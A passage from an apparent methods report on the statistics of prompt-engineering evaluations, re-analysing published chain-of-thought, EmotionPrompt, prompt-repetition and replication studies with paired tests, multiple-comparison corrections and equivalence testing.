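| "Let's think step by step"; APE's phrase (Zhou) | 40.7%, 43.0% | 30 | 0.24 | Only with 234 or fewer discordant questions |
| "Let's think step by step"; "Take a deep breath" (Yang) | 71.8%, 80.2% | 111 | below 0.001 | Always |
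| "Break this down"; "Take a deep breath" (Yang) | 79.9%, 80.2% | 4 | 0.85 | Never, on the exact test |

Kojima's 30-point gain is statistically significant under any standard significance test. Even if the new phrase had made the model miss all 137 questions it had previously answered correctly, the gain would still be about 15 standard errors above zero.

The published accuracies do not show whether APE's gain of 2.3 points is significant, so it needs a paired test. The gain is significant only if there are at most 234 discordant questions, which is 18% of the benchmark. Two step-by-step phrases might well produce fewer than that, but the model's accuracy was near 40%, and a model at that level could get many of the questions either right or wrong. Wang's rule of thumb for pairs of models would give about 320 discordant questions and a p-value of 0.09.

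APE's paper also has a result on MultiArith, a set of 600 easier arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.0%, a gain of 20 questions. By the same rule of thumb, the two benchmarks together would have roughly 415 discordant questions and a net gain of 50, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The GSM8K result alone is weak evidence, but the combined result means the phrase was probably better for that model on problems of this kind, provided that the search had not used the test questions.

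The "deep breath" phrase beat "Let's think step by step" by far more than chance could explain. Selection can't account for much of the lead either, because the search chose its phrases on training questions and Yang and colleagues then scored them on the test set. However, the phrase is famous for being the best of several, and it beat the much less known "Break this down" by only four questions. A margin that small can't be significant on the exact test, whatever the pattern of discordant answers, so the data don't show which of these two phrases is better.

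Yang and colleagues also report that APE's phrase scored 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, 13 points below Kojima's phrase, which it had beaten on GPT-3. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that phrase with Kojima's, scored 49.4%, below both. All of these gaps are highly significant. But they are differences between prompt variants on one model, so they don't show that step-by-step reasoning helps when the prompt is short and hurts when it is long.

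### A headline gain of 115%

In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to the task. They tested 11 such sentences on six models and reported a relative improvement of 115%. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the improvement from the published scores, averaging over all 11 sentences instead of taking the best. They found a relative improvement of 4.42% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, and 2.58% over all the benchmarks.

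Reporting the best sentence instead of the average over all 11 can produce a gap like this, and it introduces the selection bias described earlier. The average is a fairer test of whether emotional prompting works as a method, because a user who writes a new emotional sentence can't know in advance that it will be the best one.

Some papers report relative gains, which depend heavily on the starting score. Kojima's 30-point gain on GSM8K is a relative gain of 291% because the starting score was so low, while APE's 2.3-point gain is a relative gain of 5.6%. Averaging these percentages over tasks can exaggerate the improvement further. If a prompt raises the score on one task from 1 to 4 and leaves another at 60, the relative gains are 300% and 0%, which average 150%, but the average score rises only from 30.5 to 32, or by 4.9%.

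EmotionPrompt's average relative gain of 2.58% is 1.3 points for a model that starts at 50%. Whether a gain that small is statistically significant depends on the sample size and the number of discordant questions. The recalculation has no confidence interval, and the paper's summary scores aren't enough to compute a paired one. The recalculation shows that the headline claim was misleading, but finding out whether the small average gain is real takes new experiments, which Vaugrante and colleagues also ran.

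### An unpaired test on shared questions

Papers that do run significance tests can still choose one that does not fit their data. *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?* (McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues, 2024) compared six prompting methods on ten models to weigh accuracy against cost, using 228 questions from MMLU and 200 from each of three other benchmarks, including GSM8K. The most accurate method was self-consistency, which asks a chain-of-thought question three times and takes the most common answer, so it costs about three times as much as asking once.

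For each benchmark, one paper compares the accuracy of the two most accurate methods with an unpaired two-proportion test. But it compares the methods' costs with a paired test, which is possible only if the methods answered the same questions. The paper could therefore have used a McNemar test for accuracy, which would have been more precise.

McDonald and colleagues also applied an even stricter rule, calling a result significant only if it was significant on each of the ten models separately. If ten independent tests each had 80% power, all ten would reach significance in only 11% of studies. The tests are not quite independent because the models answer the same questions, but the rule still makes a significant result very unlikely.

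The consequences are visible in the results. On a task about working out what a pronoun refers to, self-consistency averaged 76% and the next-best methods 60%, and the paper does not mark this 16-point lead as significant. A single model with exactly those scores on 200 questions would give an unpaired p-value of about 0.0005. On GSM8K the averages were 95% and 89%, and one model with those scores would give 0.03. The paper nonetheless calls the GSM8K gain statistically insignificant and concludes that self-consistency often adds little for its price. (It describes the gain as 6.74% over standard prompting, but that is the relative gain over chain-of-thought. Standard prompting scored 86%.)

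The argument about cost may be sound, since tripling the price for six points is not worth it for many users. But it does not depend on the claim of insignificance, which comes mostly from the rule that the method must succeed on every model. That rule is appropriate only for testing the much stronger claim that self-consistency helps every one of the ten models. A better test of whether it helps them on average would average the difference between the two methods over the models for each question, then calculate a standard error from the 200 averages.

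### Five datasets as five observations

The unit of analysis is whatever a test counts as one observation. So far in this report, each benchmark question has been one observation, but a researcher with several benchmarks can also treat each benchmark's score as one. The choice of unit can matter more than the choice of test.

*Prompting Is All You Need* (Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-MvP, a method for extracting opinions from reviews. From the sentence "The wine list is excellent", for instance, a model should list the thing reviewed, its category and whether the opinion is positive. LLM-MvP asks for these elements in every possible order and takes a vote among the five answers in which the model is most confident. The researchers tested it on five datasets against ordinary prompting with one fixed order, two other prompting approaches and three models trained for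 the task.

Hellwig and colleagues compared the methods with unpaired significance tests, using each method's scores on the five datasets as its five observations. After applying Holm's correction for 84 comparisons per task, they found no significant difference in accuracy between any two methods, although the scores look quite different. The table gives F1, which penalises both missed and invented opinions, averaged over prompts with 0, 10, 50 and 100 worked examples.

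| Dataset | One fixed order | LLM-MvP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants 2015 | 56.91 | 60.71 | 3.80 |
| Restaurants 2016 | 63.61 | 66.74 | 3.13 |
| Airlines | 57.79 | 59.95 | 2.16 |
| Online courses | 37.45 | 39.79 | 2.34 |
| Hotels | 56.38 | 59.30 | 2.92 |

LLM-MvP leads on all five datasets, by two to four points. An unpaired t-test on these columns gives p = 0.66 because it compares the average difference of 2.9 points with the spread between datasets, which is more than 25 points from online courses to restaurants. That spread reflects how hard the datasets are, not how the methods differ. A paired t-test uses only the differences in the last column and gives p = 0.0006.

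The paired figure is somewhat uncertain because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. A sign test avoids the assumption, but with five datasets its p-value can't fall below 0.06. Still, the published analysis found no significant difference mainly because it had little chance of detecting one.

The same paper's measurements of energy use show this. Some of its comparisons used the Mann-Whitney test, which is based only on the ranks of the values. With five values in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, even when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. Multiplied by 84, that becomes 0.67. On the harder of the two tasks, with 100 worked examples, the method with the highest energy use consumed 2,619 milliwatt-hours per sentence, while the prompting method with the lowest consumed 14.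 The adjusted p-value for this 186-fold difference was 0.524.

Hellwig and colleagues say they report significance conservatively because running many tests risks overstating results. The caution is reasonable, but each dataset had 387 to 587 test sentences that could be used to test for significance. The McNemar test does not apply to F1, because F1 is not an average of right-or-wrong scores. Instead, a program can repeatedly swap the two methods' outputs on randomly chosen sentences, recalculate the difference in F1 each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real difference.

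### When questions and benchmarks disagree

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, ran their tests both ways. Their system chooses whether the model should answer each question directly, in its usual way or by reasoning step by step, based on how the model's uncertainty changes over the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a trial answer. The aim is to avoid unnecessary reasoning without losing accuracy, so they compared the system with using chain-of-thought on every question. This compares policies for choosing a prompt, but the statistical problem is the same as for comparing two prompts.

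With a small Llama model, the system was 1.32 points less accurate than chain-of-thought over all 23,061 questions, and a bootstrap over questions gave p = 0.001. When Xia and colleagues averaged the differences from each of their 15 benchmarks, the system was 0.88 points behind, and a test that randomly flips the signs of those differences gave p = 0.13.

The estimates differ because pooling the questions gives larger benchmarks more weight, whereas averaging the benchmarks weights them all equally. The p-values differ mainly because the effect of reasoning varies so much between benchmarks. With the same Llama model, chain-of-thought was 66 points more accurate than direct answers on GSM8K and 9 points less accurate on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Because of this variation, 15 benchmarks provide much weaker evidence about a sixteenth than 23,061 questions provide about more questions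 from the same mixture.

Both p-values are valid. A company whose users ask questions in these proportions should use the question-level result and expect a small loss. A researcher who claims that the system preserves accuracy on reasoning tasks in general should use the benchmark-level result, because that claim covers other benchmarks. Choosing between the two is the same decision as whether to cluster MMLU by subject, and the researcher should make it before seeing which analysis gives the answer they want. Xia and colleagues define both units and report both results, so readers can choose.

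The benchmark-level test does not justify the paper's claim that the system's accuracy is comparable to that of chain-of-thought. The test's estimate of −0.88 points, with a p-value of 0.13, implies a 95% interval of roughly −2.0 to +0.3 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of two points. When tested over questions rather than benchmarks, the system was significantly less accurate than chain-of-thought on all four models, by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

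Another version of the system gained 3.86 points over chain-of-thought on the Llama model, with p = 0.005 at the benchmark level. This version also generates a direct answer, then uses the official answer key to choose whichever answer is right. Users could not do this, because they have no answer key for their own questions. Xia and colleagues disclose this and also tested a selector that works without the key. It recovered between 3% and 15% of the extra accuracy on three models and lost a little on the fourth, so the significant gain came from the answer key.

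### Forty-seven inconclusive results

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of reporting. They studied prompt compression, which shortens a long text before the model reads it to make each question cheaper to answer. Their compressor uses grammatical rules, such as keeping names and negations, whereas most rival methods use a second language model to score every word. They tested it on four datasets of 200 questions at four levels of compression.

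Ma and colleagues used a paired bootstrap over questions and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each dataset. Of 56 comparisons between their own method and the strongest rival, 47 were inconclusive, nine were significant losses and none was a significant win. Few papers report such a result for their own method. Ma and colleagues also state that an inconclusive comparison shows neither that two methods differ nor that they are equivalent.

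The samples were too small to establish equivalence. On questions about research papers, with texts cut to a sixth of their length, the new compressor scored 39.5% and its strongest rival scored 47.1%. Even this 7.6-point gap was inconclusive. The paper's summary nonetheless says that the compressor performs similarly to recent methods. "Similarly" is best read as allowing for differences of several points in either direction.

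The test was harder on the new compressor than it needed to be because it used the best of seven rivals in each comparison, chosen on the same 200 questions. That rival's score probably included some good luck. If all eight methods were equally good, with accuracies near 50% and errors correlated at 0.7, the best of the seven would lead the new one by about 2.6 points on average. This selection effect may have contributed to some of the nine losses, but it can't explain the largest, since the compressor trailed by as much as 18.5 points on short reading passages. A bootstrap can allow for the selection if it picks the best rival again in every resample.

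The 56 comparisons are also not all independent. For three of the datasets, Ma and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once with a language model as grader and once by counting the words shared with the official answer. Forty-eight of the comparisons therefore form 24 pairs, and both comparisons in a pair use the same answers.

### Chance variation read as a finding

The opposite mistake is to see a pattern in ordinary sampling error. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed a well-known example in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog track of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The example was *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, who turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers to make 50 sets of 100 questions. Models scored differently from set to set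 and usually did worse than on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took both results as signs that the models' reasoning is fragile.

The post objects that chance would produce much of this spread. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points on 100 independent questions. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, even if the model's ability were the same on all of them. Real sets vary somewhat less, because a model gets some templates right every time. A spread of ten points or more is therefore not evidence of fragility until someone compares it with the spread expected from chance.

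The drop from the original questions has a similar problem. There are only 100 originals, so a model that scores 80% on them has a standard error of 4 points, however many new versions the researchers generate. In an unpaired test, a drop of less than about 8 points is not significant for such a model, and the post found no significant drop for most of the models. This does not prove that the models reason robustly. Small drops across many models are stronger evidence than a single small drop, but they are not independent, because the models share the same 100 originals, which may happen to be easier or harder than typical.

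Prompting studies invite the same misreading whenever they report the range of scores over several small samples or several wordings.

### What a table needs

Xia and colleagues report a result close to A's 20-question lead over B. On GSM8K, the small Llama model scored 75.66% with an ordinary prompt and 74.07% with chain-of-thought, or 998 correct answers against 977. The lead of 21 is significant if the two prompts disagreed on at most 113 questions, or 8.6% of the benchmark. The rule of thumb for pairs of models gives an estimate of about 250 disagreements, which would mean a p-value of 0.18. Readers can work this out from the printed accuracies, but they would need the actual number of disagreements to determine whether the lead is significant.

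For right-or-wrong scores, a table that allows the test has four counts for each pair of prompts. In the case where A wins 63 of the discordant questions and B wins 43, they are these:

| Questions | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 | 1,012 | 63 | 43 | 201 |

Readers can calculate the accuracies, the difference between them, its confidence interval and the McNemar test from this row. If each prompt answered every question several times, or if answers are not scored as right or wrong, the paper should instead report the average difference per question and its standard error. For F1 and similar measures, readers need the individual outputs.

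Besides the counts, authors should report the exact wording of each prompt, how many wordings they tried and which questions they used to choose among them, because a p-value of 0.03 means much less for the best of 50 prompts than for the only one tried. They should also report how many times they ran each prompt. If they tested on several benchmarks, readers can run a benchmark-level test from the separate scores, as with the five review datasets, but not from the average alone.

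Missing results for individual questions can limit even a careful study. Ma and colleagues compared their new compressor with eight rivals but left one, R2C, out of their significance tests because they did not have its results in a form they could pair with their own. R2C was one of the strongest rivals. On questions that draw on several documents, at the highest compression, it scored 56.7% and the new compressor 43.0%, a larger gap than any between the compressor and the seven tested rivals on that dataset. A file with one row per question and one column per prompt would prevent this problem and supply the four counts for every pair of prompts. For ten prompts on the whole of GSM8K, the file would hold 13,190 ones and zeros.

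## Replications of prompting gains

Re-analysing a published table can show that its numbers are weak evidence for a gain, but testing whether the gain appears again requires new model answers. Researchers who collect them often find a smaller gain or none. The original result may have been luck, the prompting method may help only some models on some questions, or the replication may have been too small to detect a real gain.

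### Five published effects, tested again

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tested five published claims about prompts on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They distrusted the available benchmarks, so they picked 150 error-free questions by hand from each of five. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, NumGLUE covers arithmetic, and ScienceQA covers school science. The fifth set consists of cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.

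Each model answered all 750 questions with a base prompt and with six altered ones. One added "Let's think step by step", one cast the model as an expert, one added an emotional sentence and one repeated the question. The other two opened with a short biography of a very educated or very uneducated user, because an earlier study had suggested that models give worse answers to people who seem unable to check them. For the emotional prompt, the researchers drew one of the published sentences at random for each question, so that the result would not depend on picking the sentence that happened to score best. They had already recalculated EmotionPrompt's claimed gain of 115% and found a gain of a few per cent.

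| Change to the prompt | Average change in accuracy | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 points | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Expert role | +1 point | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Emotional sentence | +1 point | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Very educated user | −1 point | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| Very uneducated user | −1 point | 1.24 | 0.27 |

None of these averages is significant. (The test statistic for emotional sentences is more consistent with a gain of about 0.3 points than with the paper's rounded figure of 1 point.) Chain-of-thought gained the most on NumGLUE, 2.78 points across all six models (p = 0.18). Its largest gain for a single model on a single benchmark was 8.67 points, for Llama 3-70B on CommonsenseQA (chi-square 2.19, p = 0.14). The same model lost 11.33 points on StrategyQA when told to think step by step, a significant loss (chi-square 4.47, p = 0.03).

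Re-reading, the other exception, significantly improved both Llama 3 models, with chi-square values of 13.13 for the smaller and 19.4 for the larger. If the models' accuracies were between 60 and 80%, these values correspond to gains of roughly 8 to 11 points. None of the other four models gained more than 2 points.

### What 150 questions could detect

The printed chi-square values appear to come from unpaired tests. For the loss on StrategyQA, an unpaired test of 120 correct answers against 103 gives the printed value of 4.47 after the usual continuity correction, which reduces the gap by one question. McNemar's test, which is paired, cannot give 4.47 for any number of discordant questions, with or without the correction. The value for the gain on CommonsenseQA also fits an unpaired test, of 95 correct answers against 108. The analysis therefore seems to have treated two sets of answers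 to the same 150 questions as answers to different questions.

At 80% accuracy, an unpaired test on 150 questions has 80% power only for differences of about 13 points or more. The original study reported an average gain of 2.7 points from re-reading, so a non-significant result for one model on one benchmark is almost no evidence for or against a gain of that size. The unpaired 95% confidence interval for the 8.67-point gain is about −2 to +19 points.

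The same gain could well have been significant in a paired test. Chain-of-thought prompting produced 108 correct answers, 13 more than the 95 it was compared with. The discordant counts in the three rows below are hypothetical, but all are consistent with these totals.

| Only chain-of-thought right | Only base prompt right | Discordant share | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 18% | 0.02 |
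| 25 | 12 | 25% | 0.047 |
| 33 | 20 | 35% | 0.10 |

The gain is significant if 37 or fewer questions are discordant. Using the unpaired test amounts to assuming about 66 discordant questions, the number expected if the two prompts' results on each question were independent.

Low power matters more than usual here because Vaugrante and colleagues began by hypothesizing that the published gains would not replicate. A weak test is more likely to miss a real effect, which hurts a researcher who expects to find one but would appear to support a researcher who expects none.

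Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. The paper tests six altered prompts on six models and five benchmarks, which makes 180 comparisons, and mentions no correction for them. A Bonferroni correction for the 30 chain-of-thought comparisons alone would raise the p-value of the StrategyQA loss from 0.03 to 1. A paired test might have given that loss a much smaller p-value before correction, so it is unclear whether the loss was real. The evidence for the gains from re-reading is much stronger, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.0004 even after correction for all 36 combinations of prompt and model.

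The result for expert roles also does not directly contradict the original study, which reported better answers when a language model compared their overall quality, whereas the replication counted correct answers. A role might make an answer more thorough without making it right more often. A larger test agrees with the replication on accuracy. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a review for life scientists, lists an experiment in which an expert persona made no significant difference on 2,410 MMLU questions. If 8% of the questions were answered correctly under only one of the two prompts, a paired test of that size would detect a difference of about 1.6 points.

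### Repeating the question when the model may not reason

A larger Google study, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), found much more support for sending the whole prompt twice, a method similar to re-reading. A language model reads from left to right, so it cannot take account of the end of a prompt when it processes the start. When the prompt is repeated, every word in the second copy comes after a complete version of the question.

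"Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs" compared stating a prompt once with stating it twice. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and told them not to reason before answering. Of 70 McNemar tests, 47 significantly favoured repetition at a threshold of 0.1 and none favoured the single prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, about seven tests would have been significant by chance, split roughly evenly between the two. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length alone does not explain the gain.

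Tests that favor the method inflate its count of 47 wins. Fourteen of the 70 tests used two artificial tasks that the researchers designed to show its usefulness. In one, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised one model's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Another 21 tests put the answer options before the question, an order in which a second reading should especially help. But even if repetition won all 35 of these tests, at least 12 of its wins came from the other 35, which included GSM8K and ordinary multiple-choice questions. By chance, those other 35 tests would produce about two wins and two losses.

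When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition won only five of 28 tests and lost one. They suggest that a model that reasons in writing often begins by restating the question, and so already repeats the part that matters. This would also explain why re-reading did little for GPT-4o in the 2024 replication, where the base prompt let models write at any length before the final answer. It does not explain why both Llama 3 models gained from re-reading.

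### A paired test of the wrong pairs

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, avoided the main statistical faults of the earlier replication. They put 200 questions from each of six datasets to GPT-4o-mini, used exact McNemar tests and applied Holm's correction. They compared ten configurations:

- a zero-shot prompt;
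- few-shot prompts with 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples;
- prompts with the five examples most similar to the question, retrieved from a pool of 100, 200 or 300;
- prompts from an automatic optimiser that had 100, 200 or 300 examples to learn from.

None of their eight tests was significant. The smallest raw p-value was 0.219, and after the correction all eight were 1.000.

The p-value of 0.219 comes from Navigate, a dataset about following directions. Few-shot prompting got 143 questions right with 300 examples and 139 with either 100 or 200. Several pairs of discordant counts could produce a lead of four questions, but only five against one gives the reported p-value. Six coin tosses can fall in 64 equally likely ways, and 14 of them are at least as lopsided as five against one, so p = 14/64 = 0.219.

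Even if all the discordant questions had favoured the leader, four against none, the p-value would have been 0.125. In the other six comparisons, the configurations' scores differed by one question, and the exact test always gives a p-value of 1 for that difference. None of the eight tests could therefore have been significant, whatever the pattern of answers.

This happened because Krazius and colleagues compared the best configuration on each dataset only with the second best. With ten configurations, some of them near-copies of each other, the top two will usually be close. They did not test larger gaps, such as the one on a set of 200 elementary mathematics questions, where retrieval from 300 examples scored 66.0% and the optimiser with 100 examples scored 51.5%, a lead of 29 questions. That lead would be significant on its own whichever questions each configuration answered correctly,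 because with those scores one can be right and the other wrong on at most 165 questions.

A reader who picks out the largest gap has to correct for the 45 pairs it was chosen from. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which studies systems where a second language model takes another pass at a question, reports a lead of the same size on a test of about the same length. The discordant questions in that test split 45 to 16, which gives p = 0.0003. If the untested gap in mathematics had a similar split, its p-value would still be about 0.015 after correction for the 45 pairs.

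Over all six datasets, retrieval from 300 examples got 940 of the 1,200 questions right and zero-shot prompting got 894. If one method was right and the other wrong on 16% of the questions, the difference of 46 has a p-value of about 0.001, or 0.008 after a correction for comparing nine configurations with zero-shot. The gain from retrieval on these tasks is therefore probably significant. But nearly all of it came from three datasets. With each dataset as one observation, the p-value is about 0.14, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of task.

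Krazius and colleagues conclude that the best prompting method depends on the task. This may be true, but it implies that the methods differ, and their tests provide no evidence of differences. A better plan would have been to choose zero-shot prompting as the baseline in advance and test the other methods against it.

A small experiment in competition mathematics took a different approach to multiple comparisons, testing all the prompts together before comparing them individually. It gave three chatbots 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each presented alone and with four prompts that added study notes or solved problems. The first test was Cochran's Q, which extends the McNemar test to several prompts and tests whether they could all be equally good. For one chatbot, a version of Gemini, this gave p = 0.031. But when the analysis compared each added prompt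 with the bare problem and corrected for the number of comparisons, no p-value fell below 0.053.

These two results are compatible. Cochran's Q can detect a difference between any of the five prompts, including two that both add material, while the follow-up tests compared prompts only with the baseline. Testing three chatbots also increased the chance of a false positive, and correcting for this by multiplying the p-value of 0.031 by three gives 0.093. With 60 problems, 15% of them discordant, the minimum detectable effect is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment is too small to show whether solved examples help a little.

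### Where chain-of-thought gains were large

The 2024 replication found an average change of zero from chain-of-thought, which seems hard to reconcile with Kojima's 30-point gain on GSM8K. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, resolve much of the conflict by separating types of question. They first collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. In these, chain-of-thought improved accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects through a series of swaps), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

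They then ran their own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets, comparing chain-of-thought with a prompt that told the model to answer immediately.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 points |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 points |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 points |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 points |
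| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 points |

"Soft reasoning" covers problems in ordinary language that take several inferences, such as murder mysteries. On GSM8K, GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 95.8% and Llama 3.1 8B from 18.5% to 85.4%. These gains amount to hundreds of questions, so they are clearly significant without a formal test.

MMLU mixes both kinds of question. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score on it by 4.1 points, from 83.4% to 87.5%, but as much as 95% of that gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. These data give little reason to expect chain-of-thought to help with law or history, despite the overall gain.

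Sprague and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test the gains in the three non-mathematical categories, across 13 datasets and 14 models. A Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/182, or 0.00027. Fifty-nine gains were significant, 26 of them on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. At this threshold, a test on 1,000 questions with 15% discordance would have 80% power only for differences of about 5.5 points or more, so many of the other gains may be real but small. The researchers also tested only for improvements, not for losses such as Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 74.9% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA.

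Three of the five benchmarks in the 2024 replication test common sense, school science or trick puzzles, which involve little calculation for chain-of-thought to improve. The StrategyQA result is harder to explain. Sprague and colleagues found that ten of the 14 models gained significantly from chain-of-thought on this benchmark, while Llama 3-70B lost 11 points in the replication. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different samples of questions, and they also compared chain-of-thought with different baselines.

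### When the baseline already reasons

The base prompt in the 2024 replication required the final answer to follow a row of hash signs but allowed any text before it. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters with the base prompt and 931 with chain-of-thought, so for that model the replication compared reasoning with somewhat longer reasoning. Its accuracy was practically the same with both prompts. GPT-3.5 often answered the base prompt briefly and still did not gain significantly from chain-of-thought, so reasoning under the base prompt cannot fully explain the lack of gains.

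Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. In a requested baseline, they asked the model for its final answer without working. In a forced baseline, they wrote the start of the answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens. Of the 20 published comparisons they examined, 16 had no safeguard against the model reasoning in its supposedly direct answers.

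Many models reason even when told not to. Twenty-nine open models wrote long answers to a third of the GSM8K questions even when told to show no working under any circumstances. They wrote long answers to almost all the questions when given a prompt with no instruction about working, which resembles the base prompt of the 2024 replication.

The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its built-in reasoning switched off. On 398 competition problems, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), which estimates what a user gains by asking for reasoning instead of a bare answer. The gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5), which estimates what the reasoning itself contributes. Both gains are valid and statistically significant.

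The baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. On GSM8K, showing the models five example questions with only their final answers lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the models were free to reason and raised it by 2.87 points when they were not. The examples led the models to answer briefly, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. A replication with a different baseline can therefore get the opposite result even if both studies are analysed correctly, and using more test questions would only make the contradiction more statistically significant.

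Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer turn reasoning off in the newest flagship models of three leading developers. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that a chain-of-thought prompt may interfere with the way such models already reason. This needs to be tested on each model. The large gains of 2022 and 2024 remain good evidence that written reasoning helps with mathematics, but they don't predict what "Let's think step by step" will add to a model that reasons anyway.

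### Has a gain really faded?

Replications often lead researchers to claim that a method has stopped working as models improved. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) make this claim about programming in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. They repeated part of a 2025 study by Khojah and colleagues that found few-shot prompting helpful for writing Python functions. On the same 195 tasks, few-shot prompting improved GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in the original data and 1.3 points in the replication.

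The gain from few-shot prompting fell from 3.9 points in the original study to 1.3 in the replication, but this fall of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error. With 8% discordant tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two independent gains has a standard error of about 2.9. The replication also scored 5.4 points lower than the original with the zero-shot prompt, on the same tasks and nominally the same model. Something other than the prompting method therefore changed between the studies, and it affected scores more than few-shot prompting did in either study.

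Rudyk and colleagues' comparison of model generations has the same weakness. Few-shot prompting solved an average of 8.3 more tasks than zero-shot with GPT-3.5 and 2.3 more with GPT-4o. The difference of six tasks, or 3.1 points, is barely larger than its standard error. They ran no significance tests, so their conclusion that few-shot prompting helps newer GPT models less is a reasonable guess that needs testing on more tasks.

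*RCCM* (2026), a study of how reasoning prompts transfer between models, checked an earlier comparison of a full and a concise prompt by collecting answers to the same 60 questions twice more. A Phi model's gain was significant in both new collections when answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, but the gains were positive and not significant when the limit was 4,096. Showing that the gain depends on the limit would require testing the difference between the gains at the two limits, because one estimate can fall just above the significance threshold and another just below it even when the true gains are equal. The repeated collections also do not show that the gain would hold on new questions, since all of them used the same 60.

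### Showing that two prompts are practically equal

Researchers who want to conclude that a method makes no useful difference need a test designed for that purpose. An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the two prompts differ by at least some margin, which the data must then rule out.

The researcher first chooses the margin, for instance 2 points, as the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a true difference of −2 points or lower, and the other whether they rule out +2 points or higher. If both are significant at 0.05, the prompts are equivalent within that margin. If D is the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin, both of these conditions must hold:

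(D + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − D) / SE > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test has a 5% risk of error and the true difference cannot be both below −m and above +m.

Equivalence takes slightly more questions to establish than a difference of the same size. If the prompts are truly equal, 80% power requires a margin of about 2.93 standard errors, so with a share d of discordant questions

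n ≈ 8.57 × d / m²

| Margin | Questions needed, 8% discordant | Questions needed, 15% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,900 | 12,900 |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| 3 points | 760 | 1,430 |
| 5 points | 270 | 510 |

If the true difference is half the margin, the required sample size nearly triples. GSM8K is therefore large enough to show that two similar prompts score within 3 points of each other, but usually not within 1 point.

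The equivalence margin determines the result, so researchers have to choose it before seeing the data. On Navigate, few-shot prompting got five questions right only with 300 examples and one only with 100. The Bonett-Price method gives a 90% interval of −0.3 to +4.3 points for the gain from the longer prompt, so the two prompts are equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. A team that would add 200 examples only for a gain of more than 5 points can keep the shorter prompt. Researchers who rank methods by gains of 2 points can't conclude from the same data either that the prompts differ or that they are equivalent.

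Two prompts can also differ significantly and still be equivalent. If prompt A leads B on MMLU by 0.8 points with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 1.2, A is significantly better than B, and the two are equivalent within 2 points.

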